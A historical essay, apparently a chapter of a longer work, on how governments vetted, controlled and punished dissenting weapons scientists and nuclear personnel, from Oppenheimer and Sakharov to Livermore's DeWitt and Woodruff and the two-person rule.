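Qian Xuesen's case shows how removing an engineer can backfire. Qian, a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance because of alleged Communist ties in the 1930s, which he denied. When he decided to go back to China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but, because of what he knew, kept him in Los Angeles under restrictions for five years. In 1955,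 during talks with China over Americans held there, the United States let him go. Unlike the US, which had many other rocket engineers, China had hardly anyone with his experience, and he went on to lead its missile program.

Groves had worried about this kind of outcome during the war. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he explained in 1954 why he had hesitated to remove suspect staff already on the project: "Are you going to drive him over to the other side or not?"

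### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The AEC then asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to start an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would use a fission explosion to ignite a much larger fusion reaction. Eight of the nine members met on October 29 and 30. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but no member endorsed a high-priority program.

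The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six, including Oppenheimer, thought it "might become a weapon of genocide" and wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought that outsiders could probably detect a test that broke the pledge. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report proposed studying how to expand production of bomb material and recommended more work on tactical atomic weapons.

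Truman overruled the committee on January 31, 1950. *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), an essay on the hearing, reports that Oppenheimer offered to resign as the committee's chairman. But he stayed on and continued to advise the program. Bethe refused Edward Teller's invitation to work on the Super, then changed his mind after the Korean War began in June 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, about three years after the committee's estimate.

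Whether the committee was right is still disputed. Thomas Murray, another AEC commissioner, thought in 1954 that events had proved Oppenheimer wrong. Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* judged in 1975 that the committee had been "basically correct".

### Charges and hearing

Lewis Strauss, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb whom Oppenheimer had once humiliated before Congress, became chairman of the AEC in 1953. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many facts but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. According to the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the White House worried that Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing officials of protecting Communists, would take up the case. On December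 3, Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets.

On December 21 Strauss showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. Oppenheimer refused to resign. Two days later Kenneth Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager, sent the formal letter. Most of the charges in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953) concerned Communist friends and donations before 1943. In the last group, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had kept opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision, had sent the committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it, and had persuaded "other outstanding scientists" not to work on it.

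Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, proposed a compromise in which the AEC would restore Oppenheimer's clearance, which would expire at the end of June 1954 anyway, and stop consulting him. Strauss and Nichols refused. The plan would have kept secrets from Oppenheimer, but that was not their only aim. Strauss had long wanted him out, and the White House did not want to look lenient.

A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard 40 witnesses between April 12 and May 6. Strauss had chosen its members, and they spent a week beforehand studying the files with Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer for the case. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers and sent Strauss and Robb at least 273 reports on what it overheard. Robb got his clearance in eight days. Garrison, Oppenheimer's lawyer, decided in February not to apply for clearance, then changed his mind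 in March. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* quotes an instruction from Strauss not to give Garrison emergency clearance or delay the hearing for him. Without clearance, Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see classified documents that Robb used in cross-examination.

| Stage in 1954 | Result | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Board, May 27 | 2–1 against Oppenheimer | Disregard for security rules, susceptibility to influence, conduct in the hydrogen bomb program |
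| General manager Nichols, June 12 | Against | Reaffirmed the board's recommendation |
| AEC commissioners, June 29 | 4–1 against | "Character" and associations (three commissioners); disloyalty (Murray) |

The best evidence against Oppenheimer was how he handled an approach from his friend Haakon Chevalier, which had nothing to do with the hydrogen bomb. In early 1943 Chevalier told him about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but waited months to report it, then gave a false account to Colonel Pash, the counterintelligence officer, and withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it. Smyth, the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, called this "inexcusable". But it had happened 11 years earlier, and Oppenheimer had told the FBI in 1946 that his first story was false. Smyth also noted that in years of surveillance nobody had found any sign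 that Oppenheimer had revealed a secret.

### The argument about enthusiasm

The Gray Board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, and it rejected the charge that he had refused to cooperate on the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision. The majority still recommended against restoring his clearance. They reasoned that he was the bomb's most influential opponent, so his enthusiastic support would have brought the project more vigor and perhaps earlier success. In their view, his opposition, along with that of others, had delayed a concerted effort and so affected the country's security, "whatever the motivation". They also thought that if he kept the same attitudes, his future work might not be "clearly consistent with the best interests of security".

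This argument could apply to almost any influential adviser who opposed a weapon. Once the government had settled the policy, he could be faulted merely because other scientists noticed his silence, even if he never disobeyed, leaked information or criticized the decision. The argument also depends on a delay that Eisenhower had publicly denied in April. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh his "degree of enthusiasm". In *Physics Today*, the council of the American Physical Society warned that such scientists might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

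In their majority opinion, the commissioners dropped the argument and maintained that neither they nor the Gray Board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 (Atomic Energy Commission [AEC], 1954). That is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that his conduct in the program was "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt. The majority's own list of character defects also included his failure to tell the AEC about a letter from Glenn Seaborg, the absent committee member, who had reluctantly leaned towards building the bomb.

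Murray rejected the enthusiasm argument most clearly. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Murray, 1954), he wrote that the government "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm" and that moral opposition need not make anyone a security risk. Yet he voted against Oppenheimer and called him disloyal, because he defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules, which he thought restricted a scientist's choice of friends.

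In June 1954 Nichols advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that Oppenheimer, whom Groves had found essential in 1943, was "far from being indispensable". Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the 1954 rules. Those stricter rules explain part of the change, but the AEC also had far less to lose by removing him, because the United States already had the hydrogen bomb, which he had advised against developing, and other people could design the next weapon.

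Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision on December 16, 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She concluded that the AEC had broken its own rules in ways that made the proceeding unfair. She did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

### What happened to dissent

The historian Jessica Wang argues in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) that anticommunism narrowed the political options open to American scientists. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the war, increasingly replaced public campaigning with quiet work on behalf of accused individuals. This helped some of them but did little to challenge the clearance system. People who had not been accused also became cautious. Federal employees interviewed by Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook for *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952) described people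 avoiding organizations, publications and topics of conversation that might look suspicious.

But scientists kept protesting. On June 7, 1954, Fred Ribe, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, started a petition against the Gray Board's decision. It drew 494 signers, 282 of them within a day (Jaeggli 2022, *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*). The Federation of American Scientists reported that another 214 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to the AEC. Strauss replied to Los Alamos that the AEC did not want "yes men" and later visited the laboratory to calm people down. Ribe later led a division there, so organizing the protest evidently didn't end his career.

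More than 80 percent of the laboratory's Theoretical Division signed the petition. In the earlier illustration with 20 engineers, that share would be 16 people, and 5 refusals were enough to stop the project. The signers were cleared staff who were hard to replace, and they had found each other within days. Their petition only warned that the decision would make it harder to recruit good scientists. They did not threaten to stop work, and they were defending a colleague rather than objecting to a weapon. Years of screening had not stopped them from organizing, though it may have kept out people who would have gone further.

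Some scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 remained influential. Rabi, who had signed a statement calling it "necessarily an evil thing", was chairing the General Advisory Committee at the time of the hearing. He and Bethe later joined Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, where Bethe worked on the case for a nuclear test ban. The largest public protest came from outside the cleared workforce. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling, whom the State Department had refused a passport in 1952, gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries. Most of them did not build weapons, so they had no weapons work to withhold.

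## Sakharov and other dissenters inside weapons laboratories

In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed most to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the Soviet leadership to stop nuclear testing while he was working in its weapons program. He kept his access to secrets for another ten years and may have helped to bring about a treaty, but he never stopped a test he opposed. Hugh DeWitt and Roy Woodruff, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, later raised objections of their own. They had less status than Sakharov and much less to fear. All three had passed their vetting years before they objected.

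### How Sakharov joined

Sakharov turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb in 1946 and 1947 because he wanted to stay in basic research with his mentor, Igor Tamm, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. In June 1948 the government assigned Tamm to study the hydrogen bomb with a group that included Sakharov. Around the same time Sakharov refused to join the Communist Party because of its past crimes, but he kept his place in the group.

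Sakharov soon lost his reluctance to work on the bomb. He believed a Soviet bomb would keep the peace by matching the American one, and later wrote that he had felt like a soldier in a "scientific and technological war". In 1950 he and Tamm moved to the secret city of Sarov, where they developed Sakharov's "layer cake", an atomic bomb surrounded by alternating shells of fusion fuel and uranium. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953.

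Tamm then returned to academic work in Moscow, and Sakharov took over his post. The Academy of Sciences elected Sakharov a full member at 32. The state gave him a Stalin Prize, a luxurious country house and the first of three Hero of Socialist Labor medals, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*.

### Soviet controls on weapons scientists

Sarov, code-named Arzamas-16, was a closed city about 500 kilometers from Moscow. Officials ringed it with barbed wire, barred outsiders and removed it from maps. Prisoners built much of it. Sakharov, in memoirs quoted on the archive site sakharov.space, describes lines of prisoners passing his curtained windows every morning, followed by guard dogs.

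Much as at Los Alamos, the physicists had more freedom inside the laboratory than people had outside it. They discussed politics quite openly and could read Western journals, which gave the state's most trusted designers ideas that it kept from nearly everyone else. One of these journals was the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where American scientists argued about the bomb. Sakharov found one of his models there in Leo Szilard, who had organized the 1945 petition.

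Ordinary institutes had a "first department", a secrecy office that answered to the secret police (the KGB from 1954). It kept the classified papers, controlled who could read them, and had a say in foreign travel and publication. The police also recruited informers. One physicist who had studied in Moscow during Stalin's rule later guessed that the police had forced about 15 percent of scientists to write denunciations. Anyone hoping to organize a refusal would have had to assume that one of the people involved was an informer.

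Screening covered political opinions as well as family ties, but officials made exceptions for people they needed. Sakharov recalled that a commission vetting senior staff in the early 1950s asked him about genetics, which Stalin's regime had condemned as a false science. He defended it and was not punished. His colleague Lev Altshuler gave the same answer and nearly lost his job, but Sakharov and another physicist interceded for him.

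By 1955, two armed KGB officers, known as "secretaries", lived next door to Sakharov to protect him and to prevent "undesirable contacts".

### The 1955 test

In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb with a design that could be scaled up to any power. Wellerstein (2014), in *Sakharov's turning point*, describes the test using Sakharov's memoirs. A layer of warm air above the site bent the shock wave back towards the ground, which the planners had not allowed for. A trench collapsed and killed a young soldier, and a shelter collapsed on a two-year-old girl. Sakharov did not hold himself personally responsible, but he "could not escape a feeling of complicity".

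At the banquet that night, Sakharov gave the first toast, hoping that future bombs would explode as successfully "but always over test sites and never over cities". Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin replied with a joke about an old man who prays to an icon to make him hard and guide him. His wife tells him to pray only for hardness, because she can do the guiding. Sakharov took this to mean that scientists would build the weapon and the Party and the military would decide how to use it. He wrote that he already knew this, but hearing it that way "completely altered my thinking".

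That may make the change seem tidier than it was. He wrote the memoirs decades later, and reconstructed part of them from memory after the KGB stole three notebooks of the manuscript in 1981. He also kept designing bombs for more than a decade after the banquet.

### Counting deaths from fallout

Sakharov next taught himself enough genetics to estimate how many people the tests were killing. American newspapers had reported in 1957 on a "clean" bomb that would produce almost no fallout. He calculated that even a clean bomb would release neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years. He assumed that no dose of radiation is too small to do harm, and estimated 6,600 deaths per megaton, spread across the world over 8,000 years.

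The largest Soviet test, in 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons. At Sakharov's rate, that explosion would eventually kill some 330,000 people, or about 40 a year worldwide. It troubled him most that nobody could ever identify the victims.

Edward Teller, Sakharov's American counterpart, published the opposite view the same year, 1958. He estimated that fallout from testing shortened the average life by about two days, while smoking a pack of cigarettes a day shortened it a thousand times more. A tiny risk to each of several billion people still adds up to many deaths. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the benefits of testing justified those deaths, not about the physics, and Teller thought they did. Most hydrogen bomb designers in both countries seem to have agreed with him.

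Premier Nikita Khrushchev personally endorsed the publication of Sakharov's article. He had just announced a halt to Soviet tests, and the article helped him criticize the Americans for continuing theirs. When Khrushchev decided a few months later to resume testing, Sakharov persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear program, to go and argue against it, but Khrushchev refused to change his decision.

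### Objecting and building

Khrushchev announced another round of tests at a meeting with the weapons scientists in July 1961. Sakharov was the only one who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that the tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to people who understood it. Sakharov obeyed, and he supervised the work that produced the 50-megaton bomb tested that October.

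Sakharov opposed nuclear tests to Khrushchev's face, but the authorities did not punish him. He kept his access, presumably because he went on delivering weapons. At a Kremlin banquet in 1962, he sat between Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev, who hugged him in front of the leadership, according to the London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, by contrast, had lost his clearance in 1954 partly for showing too little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb.

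Later in 1962 Sakharov learned that the government planned to test two hydrogen bombs of very similar design. He thought the second test pointless and expected its fallout to kill people, so he pleaded with his superiors and with Khrushchev to cancel it. The test went ahead, and he put his head down on his desk and wept. By then the Soviet Union had a second weapons laboratory, in the Urals, so it could probably have continued weapons work even if his laboratory had stopped.

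Sakharov had more success in 1963, when he suggested a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. Officials liked the idea, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that summer. It is hard to tell how much his suggestion mattered. The Americans had proposed something similar years earlier, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both sides reasons to want an agreement. The treaty also let the laboratories keep developing weapons, which made it much easier for both governments to accept than a ban on all tests.

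### How he lost his protection

Sakharov stayed at Sarov partly because he thought he would lose his influence if he left. He refused a second invitation to join the Party in 1965. When he wrote to the government in support of dissidents, it cut his salary and removed him from one of his administrative posts, but he kept his access to secrets. In July 1967 he used the secret mail to argue for an American proposal to limit missile defenses. He also asked permission to publish an article on the subject, but the authorities refused.

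Sakharov wrote a long essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom, which called for the socialist and capitalist systems to converge. He did not try to hide it. A secretary at Sarov retyped the manuscript and, as a matter of routine, passed a copy to the KGB. Even then, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, recommended only that a senior Party official talk to him, according to a review of Sakharov's KGB file published by the CIA. The KGB was reluctant to condemn someone whom the state had honored so highly.

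A Dutch newspaper published the essay on July 6, 1968. Sakharov heard the news on foreign radio four days later and wrote in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Sakharov*, that it gave him "the most profound feeling of satisfaction". The next morning he told Yuli Khariton, the scientific director at Sarov, who said only that he had known it would happen. The authorities barred Sakharov from secret work that month and formally dismissed him from the bomb program the following year.

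Sakharov's technical importance had already faded by then, since other people could design bombs from proven principles. The government now used the secrets he knew as a reason to confine him, citing them in 1975 when it refused to let him travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. In January 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, it stripped him of his state awards and sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He stayed there for almost seven years, until Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned in December 1986 to tell him he could go home. The Academy of Sciences never expelled him.

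### Why Khariton and Zeldovich did not join him

Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who led the other group of theorists at Sarov, were as eminent as Sakharov. If the three had refused together around 1961, Khrushchev would have had a much bigger problem. The evidence on why they didn't is thin, and much of it comes from Sakharov.

The simplest explanation is that they disagreed with him. They had helped to build the bomb because they thought it would deter an American attack, and most designers considered the fallout a minor harm by comparison. They may also have been afraid. Both men were Jewish and had worked through Stalin's last years, when an official campaign drove many Jews out of their jobs. Sakharov was an ethnic Russian with a politically clean record, so he could lose more official favor before he was in danger.

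Khariton, who also had a laboratory to protect, was one of 40 academicians who signed a public letter condemning Sakharov in 1973. Zeldovich, who had left weapons work for astrophysics in the 1960s, did not sign. Tamm had left earlier for academic physics. The Soviet system could tolerate such departures because the program lost talented people one at a time, and nobody outside had to know whether conscience played any part.

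### Hugh DeWitt's long argument with Livermore

Controls on dissenters at American laboratories were milder. Hugh DeWitt joined Livermore in 1957 as a theoretical physicist and mostly did basic research on plasmas. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. DeWitt swore an affidavit that the information was already public, much of it in an encyclopedia article by Teller. The government eventually dropped the case.

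Science for the People's 1988 magazine issue *Science and the Military*, which includes an article based on an interview with DeWitt, describes what followed. The laboratory reprimanded him, and officials charged him with mishandling classified information and tried to start proceedings against his clearance. He faced possible imprisonment. Scientists, scientific societies and members of Congress came to his defense, and officials dropped the charges after about a year.

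DeWitt concluded that publicity was his best protection. *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban* (DeWitt, 1983) argued that a complete ban was feasible and accused the weapons laboratories of lobbying against one. Its main example was a 1978 meeting at which the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos urged President Carter not to agree to a ban. The director of Los Alamos later said that they had changed Carter's mind.

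By 1988 DeWitt believed that managers were using his performance ratings to force him out. Two unsatisfactory ratings in a row would have let them start dismissal proceedings. He said they could not call his research bad, because other physicists respected it, so they called it irrelevant to the laboratory's program. He expected to lose his job within months. He stayed until he retired in 1996 but "paid a heavy price", according to an obituary by fellow physicists, *Hugh Edgar DeWitt* (Gould, 2014).

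DeWitt said that a few colleagues shared his concerns but kept quiet because managers could block promotions and raises. José Fulco, a University of California physicist, wrote in Physics and Society (1989) that he knew of only "a handful of strong dissenters" among more than 2,000 technical and scientific staff. He thought the university, which managed Livermore for the government, did too little to protect dissent. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was more positive in the same issue. He doubted that a military or industrial manager would have let such critics speak at all.

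DeWitt could reach the public but had little leverage over the weapons program. It didn't depend on his plasma research, so his resignation wouldn't have delayed any warheads.

### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Woodruff was much closer to the center of the program, and he did not oppose nuclear weapons. He ran Livermore's nuclear design work from 1980 and became associate director for defense systems in 1984. One of his projects was the X-ray laser, which was supposed to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy missiles in flight. It was an important part of the early case for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program.

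Woodruff thought that Teller, who had helped to found Livermore, was overselling the laser to senior officials. He twice drafted a letter to correct him. Both times the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said he would prefer that Woodruff not send it. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an audit for Congress, compares the letters:

| Teller's letter | Teller's claim | Woodruff's draft correction | Batzel's reason for holding it back |
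| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, December 1983 | Test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and the laser was ready for engineering | The agreement was only "qualitative", basic physics questions remained, and nobody had established a military use | Keyworth was a physicist and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist" |
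| To Paul Nitze, chief arms control negotiator, December 1984 | One laser the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | The draft discussed funding, which should go through the Department of Energy, and Woodruff could make his case in person |

Woodruff was only partly silenced. He met Keyworth briefly in February 1984, and a year later he spent about two hours with Nitze, going through Teller's letter in detail. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, and he never got to present his view to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, or William Casey, the director of the CIA, who had both heard the optimistic version. A former head of another weapons laboratory reviewed the affair for the Department of Energy and concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record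 would have been more complete if it had included more of Woodruff's views.

Once Batzel had said no, Woodruff could not legally take the technical details to a newspaper or an open hearing, because they were classified. Classification had not by itself stopped the letters, since Keyworth and Nitze were both cleared to read them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), Woodruff said the public would never know exactly which claims were in dispute, because the information was "legitimately classified". GAO's public report replaces the key dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so a reader cannot tell how far apart Teller's timetable and Woodruff's were.

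In October 1985 Woodruff gave up his post because he felt that staying lent his credibility to Teller's claims. He later alleged that Batzel then downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and barred him from assignments that would make him visible. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the university. It became public that October, after someone mailed a copy to a group of scientists critical of missile defense. Woodruff called the disclosure "totally inappropriate", but it helped him more than two years of going through official channels had. GAO opened its inquiry, and by December he was running the laboratory's treaty verification program.

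GAO's findings did not fully support him. Most of the claims he objected to were similar to claims in the laboratory's official reports, including some of his own. In a January 1984 memo to Keyworth, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, he had written that two of three test measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The Livermore scientists whom GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate, and GAO did not try to settle the question. Hardman's *UC Berkeley* (2016), a history hostile to the university, reports that five of the eight scientists later complained that GAO had misrepresented them; GAO stood by its report.

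Woodruff's caution about the laser itself has held up much better than Teller's optimism, because the United States never built a working weapon of this kind.

Energy Secretary John Herrington took Teller's side in July 1988. Speaking at Livermore, he said scientists should fight out such disputes "inside the lab", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff had tried that first, and he eventually left for Los Alamos. In 2014, Los Alamos fired James Doyle, who told the Center for Public Integrity (2014) that officials had used classification to censor an article he had written and to retaliate against him for it.

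### Convictions that change with the work

Vetting at entry could not have identified Sakharov or Woodruff as a future objector. In 1948 Sakharov was a patriot who thought the bomb would prevent war. His doubts came from what he learned on the job, including the deaths in 1955 and the biological effects of fallout. Joseph Rotblat's views had changed in a similar way at Los Alamos, and he left the project after Germany no longer looked likely to build a bomb. Woodruff's loyalty to weapons work may have made him more likely to object, because he cared whether the laboratory's claims about its weapons were true.

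If experience of the work later doubled each screened engineer's chance of refusing, the chance of a veto in the earlier illustration would rise from about 4 percent back to 37 percent. That would be a serious problem for a government that vetted engineers only at the start of their careers.

But the Livermore case suggests that people's views rarely change that much, or that people rarely act on them when they do. If Fulco's "handful" of dissenters was about 5 people in 2,000, and each of the 20 engineers in the illustration had the same 1 in 400 chance of refusing, a veto would be practically impossible. More people surely have private doubts than dissent publicly, but a veto requires people who will act on their doubts.

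Sakharov's opposition also came late. If he had refused to work in 1950 or 1951, when his layer cake design existed only on paper, he might have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but he wanted to build it then. By the time he opposed the tests, he had already given the state most of what it needed from him. His status got him meetings with Khrushchev and a hearing for his ideas, but stopping a test would have required other designers to refuse with him.

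The X-ray laser project probably suffered most from the departure of Peter Hagelstein, the young physicist who had worked out the laser's basic theory. When he left Livermore for a non-military post in 1986, colleagues called it a severe blow to the project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986). Hagelstein would not discuss his reasons, and the work went on without him.

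## Nuclear reliability programs and the two-person rule

The people who guard, maintain and launch finished nuclear weapons are under much closer personal control than Sakharov, DeWitt and Woodruff were in the weapons laboratories. In the United States, they are subject to the personnel reliability program and the two-person rule. These controls guard against someone who would use, steal or damage a weapon without permission. They do not help an officer who receives a properly authenticated order and suspects that it is wrong. In 1973 the Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile training after he asked about that situation.

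### How commanders certify and remove people

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last changed in 2022, divides nuclear jobs into two categories. People in "critical" positions, such as missile crews and the technicians who replace weapon components, could launch a weapon or tamper with one undetected. People in "controlled" positions, such as crane operators and most guards, get close to weapons but lack the knowledge to launch them or tamper with them undetected. Critical positions require eligibility for Top Secret information, and controlled positions require eligibility for Secret. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) reported the same two levels in September 2025. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) sets similar rules for people with unescorted access to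 nuclear explosive devices and certain nuclear materials.

Candidates for nuclear weapons duty need more than a security clearance. A certifying official, who must know the candidate well enough to judge them continually, reviews their personnel file and interviews them. Medical staff review their health records, and the candidate takes a drug test. Candidates must be alert, competent, emotionally stable and loyal, and must "have a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". SEAD 4, the government's standard for clearances, doesn't require that attitude, so someone who thinks nuclear war is immoral could get a clearance and still fail the reliability screening.

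Certified people agree to let officials look at their medical, police and credit records. They must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. In some command-and-control posts they also face random polygraph tests.

If a doubt comes up about someone, the certifying official can suspend them for up to three months and can extend the suspension to a year. To remove someone permanently, the official decertifies them and gives written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior official then reviews the case. If that official agrees, the decision goes on the person's permanent record, and only the head of their military service or agency can reinstate them.

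Some findings require removal, including drug trafficking, past use of any drug that could cause flashbacks, and loss of a security clearance. So does "loss of confidence by the certifying official" in the person's reliability. This last ground makes it much easier to remove a missile officer than to revoke a clearance. A person can normally appeal a revocation to a separate panel. The services must provide some due process for removals too, but the review that the Department of Defense prescribes stays within the chain of command.

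Objectors could also be impossible to identify in the removal statistics. The services report removals each year by reason, under headings such as personal conduct, finances and alcohol, but none for objecting to the mission. A commander could, without breaking any rule, record a moral objection under emotional, mental and personality disorders, because the warning signs for these include "poor attitude or lack of motivation."

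### How many people the program covers

In the mid-1970s the program covered roughly 120,000 people, and commanders decertified about 5,000 of them a year, many for drug use. At that rate, about 4 percent a year, some 15 percent of a group would be removed over four years. These figures date from a time when the arsenal was far larger and drug use in the military was a serious problem.

The latest detailed count is for December 31, 2016, in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017):

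| Service | Personnel Reliability Program | Separate Air Force program for guards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force | 5,919 | 36,464 |
| Navy | 3,880 | – |
| Marine Corps | 693 | – |
| Army | 111 | – |
| Total | 10,603 | 36,464 |

The fall from 120,000 to 10,603 overstates the change, because the Air Force had moved its guards to a separate program. The combined total of 47,067 is a fairer comparison. Recent removal totals are much harder to find than the old ones, so it isn't clear whether commanders remove people more or less readily than they did in the 1970s.

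### What the second person is for

The two-person rule means that nobody may be alone with a weapon in storage and maintenance areas. The second person has to be certified and understand the work well enough to notice a wrong step. The Department of Defense applies the same principle in its definition of access, so a visitor doesn't count as having access if a certified person who could detect an unauthorized act is watching. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, since the services haven't fully checked either of them.

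Launching a Minuteman missile requires two crews of two officers, each crew in its own underground launch center. When an order arrives, the two officers in a crew check its codes and then turn their keys at the same time. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017) explains that one crew's key turn only sends a "launch vote", and that a second vote has to come from another crew. A rogue officer would therefore need a partner in the same launch center and two more in another.

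The system may have had weaknesses. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a leading critic of nuclear command, claimed to have worked out how to launch his missiles without authorization. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) gives the number of missiles as 200 in one passage and 150 in another.

The two officers check only whether the order is authentic. They have almost no information for judging whether it is lawful or sensible. A correct code shows that the order came through the proper channel, but it does not show the president's state of mind or reasons. The second officer is there to catch a partner who departs from procedure, which, when the order is valid, includes a partner who refuses to turn a key.

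### Harold Hering's question

Hering had flown rescue helicopters under fire in Vietnam and expected promotion to lieutenant colonel. In 1973, as the Watergate scandal worsened for President Nixon, Hering was in missile training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. After a class, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that some check existed to stop one man from launching on a whim, according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*.

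The Air Force pulled Hering out of the class. He told a board of inquiry that his officer's oath allowed him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed some way to tell whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force said this was beyond his need-to-know. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he left the service and became a truck driver.

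The Air Force used need-to-know to shut down a question that may have had no answer, even a classified one. Blair, who later studied nuclear command for Congress with a very high clearance, told Slate that nobody had yet found an answer.

Hering lost his Air Force career for asking how to recognize a lawful order, although he had refused nothing and had said he would obey lawful orders. The Air Force did have a reasonable argument, because deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the missiles will be launched, and a crew that stops to debate the order weakens that belief. Decades later, Hering said that perhaps he "was not a good match" for the job, but that he would still ask the question.

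The question still drew public attention after the Air Force removed Hering. *The New York Times* reported the board's decision, the case led the journalist Ron Rosenbaum to write a long article for *Harper's*, and Congress heard about it in 1976 at hearings on the president's nuclear authority. The coverage and hearings did not give missile crews a way to check an order. Hering had revealed no secrets, so the Air Force could dismiss him but could not prosecute him as a leaker.

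### Who could say no to the president

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) treats this power as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* puts more weight on policy tradition dating to a 1948 National Security Council paper. If tradition is the main basis, a president could presumably accept limits without a constitutional amendment.

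The president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, including a first strike. Senator Bob Corker made this point in 2017 when he opened the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), and he added that nobody can revoke an order once it has been given and verified. Defenders of sole authority usually cite speed, because a Russian missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves no time to consult Congress. That reason may not apply to a first strike, when there may be days or weeks to consult.

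General Robert Kehler, who commanded US nuclear forces from 2011 to 2013, told the senators that the military "does not blindly follow orders". He said a nuclear order has to be legal, which means the attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not do disproportionate harm. He considered himself and other senior leaders responsible for applying those tests.

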